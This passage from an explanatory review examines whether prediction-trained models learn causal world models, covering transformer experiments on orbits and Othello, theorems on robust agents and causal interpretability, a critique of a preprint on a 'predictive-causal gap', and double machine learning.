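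1. Create 100 small datasets in which the output is a simple function of those quantities.
2. Train a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset, and record its predictions for new orbits.
3. Compare the pattern of predictions with that of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true quantities directly.

The transformer often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different physical states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

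The researchers also trained the model to predict gravitational force. Given the correct forces for 1% of the observations in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on thousands of simulated systems, applied it to five random samples and used symbolic regression to find the law its predictions followed. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². For one sample the regression returned cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), for another sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), and three of the five laws did not include the distance r. From the oracle's predictions, the regression returned Newton's law every time.

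A planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its mass, because light and heavy planets follow the same path around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues largely addressed this possible objection by including two correct force values from every test orbit in the training data. Because the masses in an orbit do not change, the transformer then only had to work out the effect of distance. They trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the recovered law was again wrong.

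The five strange formulas are weaker evidence than the poor predictions. Symbolic regression returns the best formula it can find even when the predictions follow no simple law, so five formulas do not imply that the transformer contains five laws of gravity. The formulas also describe the network after further training on forces, so they do not show how it predicted orbits before that training. The experiment does show that learning to predict orbits almost perfectly did little to help the transformer learn about forces.

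A similar experiment with the board game Othello suggests a reason. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network to predict the next move from the moves so far, and about 90% of the networks' top predictions were legal. When the researchers then trained networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed board was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. A network can predict legal moves if it knows just enough about the board to tell which moves are legal, so it can confuse boards that differ in other ways.

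The Othello transformer also showed no benefit from its training on the part of the probe that measures whether a network treats identical boards alike. It scored 0.703, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, while a transformer not trained on the game scored 0.708. Networks that did better on the probe also learned new tasks about the board more successfully.

The contrast with the particle experiments fits Buijsman's caution. The graph network received masses and positions, predicted accelerations and had to add up contributions from pairs of particles, whereas the transformer received only a sequence of positions. Vafa and colleagues point out that Lemos and colleagues (2023) did recover Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data, using a graph network with Newton's laws of motion built in.

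### When good decisions require a causal model

Two theorems show that some abilities require knowledge of how the world works. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider agents that make decisions under distribution shifts, which are changes in how their environment behaves. They prove that an agent whose decisions stay close to optimal across a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the variables that matter to its goal. If its decisions are always optimal, the model is exact.

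The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent sees a barometer and bets on whether a storm will come, with equal stakes either way. A low reading normally makes a storm likely, so the agent bets on one. If someone forces the needle to "low" every day, storms still come on only 20% of days, so a good agent stops betting on them. This change in the agent's bets reveals that the needle does not cause storms.

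An observer can find the exact chance of a storm with the needle forced down by mixing in days on which a storm is certain. If those days make up a share q of all days, the overall chance of a storm is 0.2 + 0.8q. The agent should start betting on storms again when this passes one half, at q = 37.5%. An observer who sees the agent switch at that point can calculate the original 20%.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. The agent's decision must not change the variables that its payoff depends on, and the shifts must sometimes change which decision is best. The shifts must also include interventions on all the relevant variables and mixtures of those interventions. Finally, the agent must know, or be able to find out, which shift it faces. If it learns this from new data, some of its causal knowledge may come from those data rather than from its original training.

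In a 2025 follow-up, Richens, Abel and colleagues show that an observer can estimate how an unchanging environment behaves from the choices of an agent that can pursue many goals in it. For example, the observer lets the agent choose between two goals, having an action succeed at most k times in ten tries or having it succeed more than k times. If the true success rate is 70%, a good agent chooses "more than k" for k up to 6 and "at most k" from k = 7, so the observer estimates the rate at about 70%. The estimates improve as the goals get longer and the agent gets better at achieving them.

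This result assumes that the agent can observe the full state of an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from any other. An agent that optimizes only for the next step need not have learned such a model. The recovered model also contains less than a full causal model. It gives the probability of each next state after each action, but does not necessarily show how the variables within a state affect one another.

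Neither theorem implies that a model trained only to predict has learned causes. A prediction can count as a decision, but the first theorem then applies only if the prediction stays accurate under interventions. Ordinary training rewards accuracy only on data like the training data. The pneumonia model predicts accurately as long as the hospital sends asthma patients to intensive care, and fails once the hospital stops. Vafa and colleagues' transformer also adapted badly to new tasks, so it lacked the kind of flexibility that, according to these theorems, implies a model of the world.

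### Which counterfactual questions a model can answer

Even questions about a predictor's own output can require causal knowledge of the world. Suppose a network rates how attractive a face is, and a user asks how it would have rated a woman if she had smiled. A smile changes more than the mouth, so the answer depends on how the rest of the photograph would have changed.

Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *From Black-box to Causal-box*, work out when ordinary data are enough to answer such a question. They call a type of model causally interpretable for a question if any two models of that type that fit the data equally well must give the same answer. Their criterion is:

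T ⊆ W ∪ ND(W)

T is the set of features the model uses, W is the set of features changed in the question, and ND(W) is the set of features that W does not affect. The model may use only the changed features and features they do not affect.

Smiling tends to raise the cheekbones, so a model that uses cheekbones fails the criterion for questions about smiling. Like the two versions of the smoking model, two causal models can predict the same results for every survey and experiment but differ on whether a particular smiling person would still have high cheekbones if she stopped smiling.

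A network that takes the whole photograph as input always fails the criterion, because every feature affects the photograph. Anyone can still run an edited photograph through the network and see exactly what it outputs, but the data do not determine which edit shows what she would really have looked like.

When a model passes, the answer comes from ordinary predictions:

P(Ŷ after the change | x) = Σₜ P(Ŷ | t with W set to its new values) × P(t | x)

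Here x is the photograph, Ŷ is the model's prediction, and the sum runs over possible values t of the features in T. One network estimates the features from the photograph, the user changes those named in the question, and the model makes its prediction from the edited features. The user only needs to know which features the change would affect, not the whole causal graph.

The criterion creates a trade-off, because adding features can improve a model's accuracy but never increases the number of questions it can answer. Any set of questions has a single largest set of features that keeps them all answerable. Hwang and colleagues tested this on images of coloured digits in which the digit affected a bar at the top. A model using digit, colour and bar was the most accurate, but its estimates were badly wrong for questions about changing the digit. A model using only digit and colour was less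 accurate but estimated the effect correctly. On photographs of faces, a model using only smiling and gender gave higher ratings when the researchers changed "not smiling" to "smiling", but there was no true answer to compare this with.

These guarantees concern the model's prediction, not the real outcome. To find out how a patient's predicted risk would change without asthma, a hospital would have to leave the level of care out of the model, because asthma affects the care a patient gets. The answer would then be well defined, but it could still be a poor guide to asthma's effect on the real outcome.

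### A claimed limit on prediction

Liu's single-author preprint *The Predictive-Causal Gap* (2026) makes the far broader claim that prediction is structurally the wrong training goal for learning causes, and that neither more data nor larger networks can help. The theorem behind this claim is much narrower.

It concerns a system s and its environment e, which change over time. An encoder compresses them into one number, y = w₁s + w₂e, where w₁² + w₂² = 1. The goal is to predict the next value of y from the current one, and the error is:

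R = Var(y) − Cov(y_next, y)² / Var(y)

The theorem states that for some systems, the encoder with the lowest error is not the one that tracks s alone. The proof uses this example:

- s_next = 0.05 × s − 0.90 × e + noise
- e_next = 0.98 × e + noise

The preprint gives the errors for three encoders. The other two columns follow from its parameters.

| Encoder | Error | Variance of y | Share of variance predicted |
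|---|---|---|---|
| System only | 0.174 | 2.312 | 92% |
| Environment only | 0.100 | 2.525 | 96% |
| Best mixture | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.2% |

The best mixture has a low error because it hardly varies, even though its past is almost useless for predicting its future. The example therefore shows a weakness of this error measure and is little evidence about prediction in general. The mixture also gives slightly more weight to the system than to the environment (0.72 against 0.69), whereas the theorem in the main text requires the opposite, so the example supports only the weaker version in the supplement, that the best encoder differs from the system-only one.

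Liu also uses "causal" in an unusual sense. When he changed the goal to predicting the system's next value, the best encoder tracked the environment almost exclusively. He counts this as a failure, even though the environment is the main cause of that next value in these equations.

The experiments add little support. Across 2,695 small networks, the system accounted for an average of 0.49 of the sensitivity, so the networks responded about equally to system and environment. In a non-linear test, 55% of networks that predicted both parts were "environment-dominant", compared with 24% of networks that predicted only the system. The supplement calls this signal weak. With a slightly stricter threshold, the counts fall to one of 51 networks and none of 49.

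Liu puts more weight on what happened when the environment changed. The typical error of networks that predicted both parts rose by a factor of 1.82, while the error of the others stayed the same. But the change doubled the environment's random noise, which raised the unavoidable error for one step ahead from 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13 to 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25, a factor of 1.92. Even a perfect predictor of both parts would have shown about the same increase as these networks.

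Still, the goal of predicting everything does not single out the variables a scientist cares about. The Othello networks are a more convincing example of this.

### Evidence that can close the gap

Data from several environments can reveal causal effects that data from a single environment may not. Suppose that a second hospital in the pneumonia example gives every patient ordinary care, and that 15% of its asthma patients die, three times the rate in the first hospital. The difference shows how much intensive care helps these patients, provided that the two hospitals treat similar people and differ in nothing else that affects survival. Assigning care at random would remove the need for this assumption, but doctors could hardly withhold intensive care from patients who seem to need it.

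Where experiments are impossible, researchers can use causal structure that they already know. Buijsman recommends double machine learning, a method that Chernozhukov and colleagues developed for estimating the effect θ of a treatment T on an outcome y when other variables X affect both:

- y = θT + g(X) + noise
- T = m(X) + noise

Researchers train one model to predict the treatment from X and another to predict the outcome from X. They subtract these predictions from the actual values and estimate the treatment's effect from how the remainders vary together. Flexible predictors handle most of the estimation, but researchers first need the causal graph to decide which variables belong in X. Leaving out a confounder biases the estimate, and including a mediator such as intensive care means the estimate no longer covers the whole effect.

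Buijsman's example is a study of oil spills by Cao and colleagues (2022). They started from a causal graph and estimated that chemical dispersants speed up the breakdown of oil by increasing the number and productivity of the cells that consume it. The effect was negative at low salinity and positive at high salinity.

Algorithms that try to learn the graph itself from data are less dependable. Buijsman reports that one neural method found a true arrow in 54 of 100 runs and its reverse in 35. The method also included the same false arrow in 95 runs, so a result that appears in nearly every run can still be wrong.

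An extracted equation also gives researchers something specific to test. Cosmologists can't move a dark matter halo, but they can rerun a simulation with different starting conditions. If the formula from Cranmer and colleagues described a causal effect of the neighbouring masses, it should still predict the concentration correctly when researchers change those masses and keep the other starting conditions the same.
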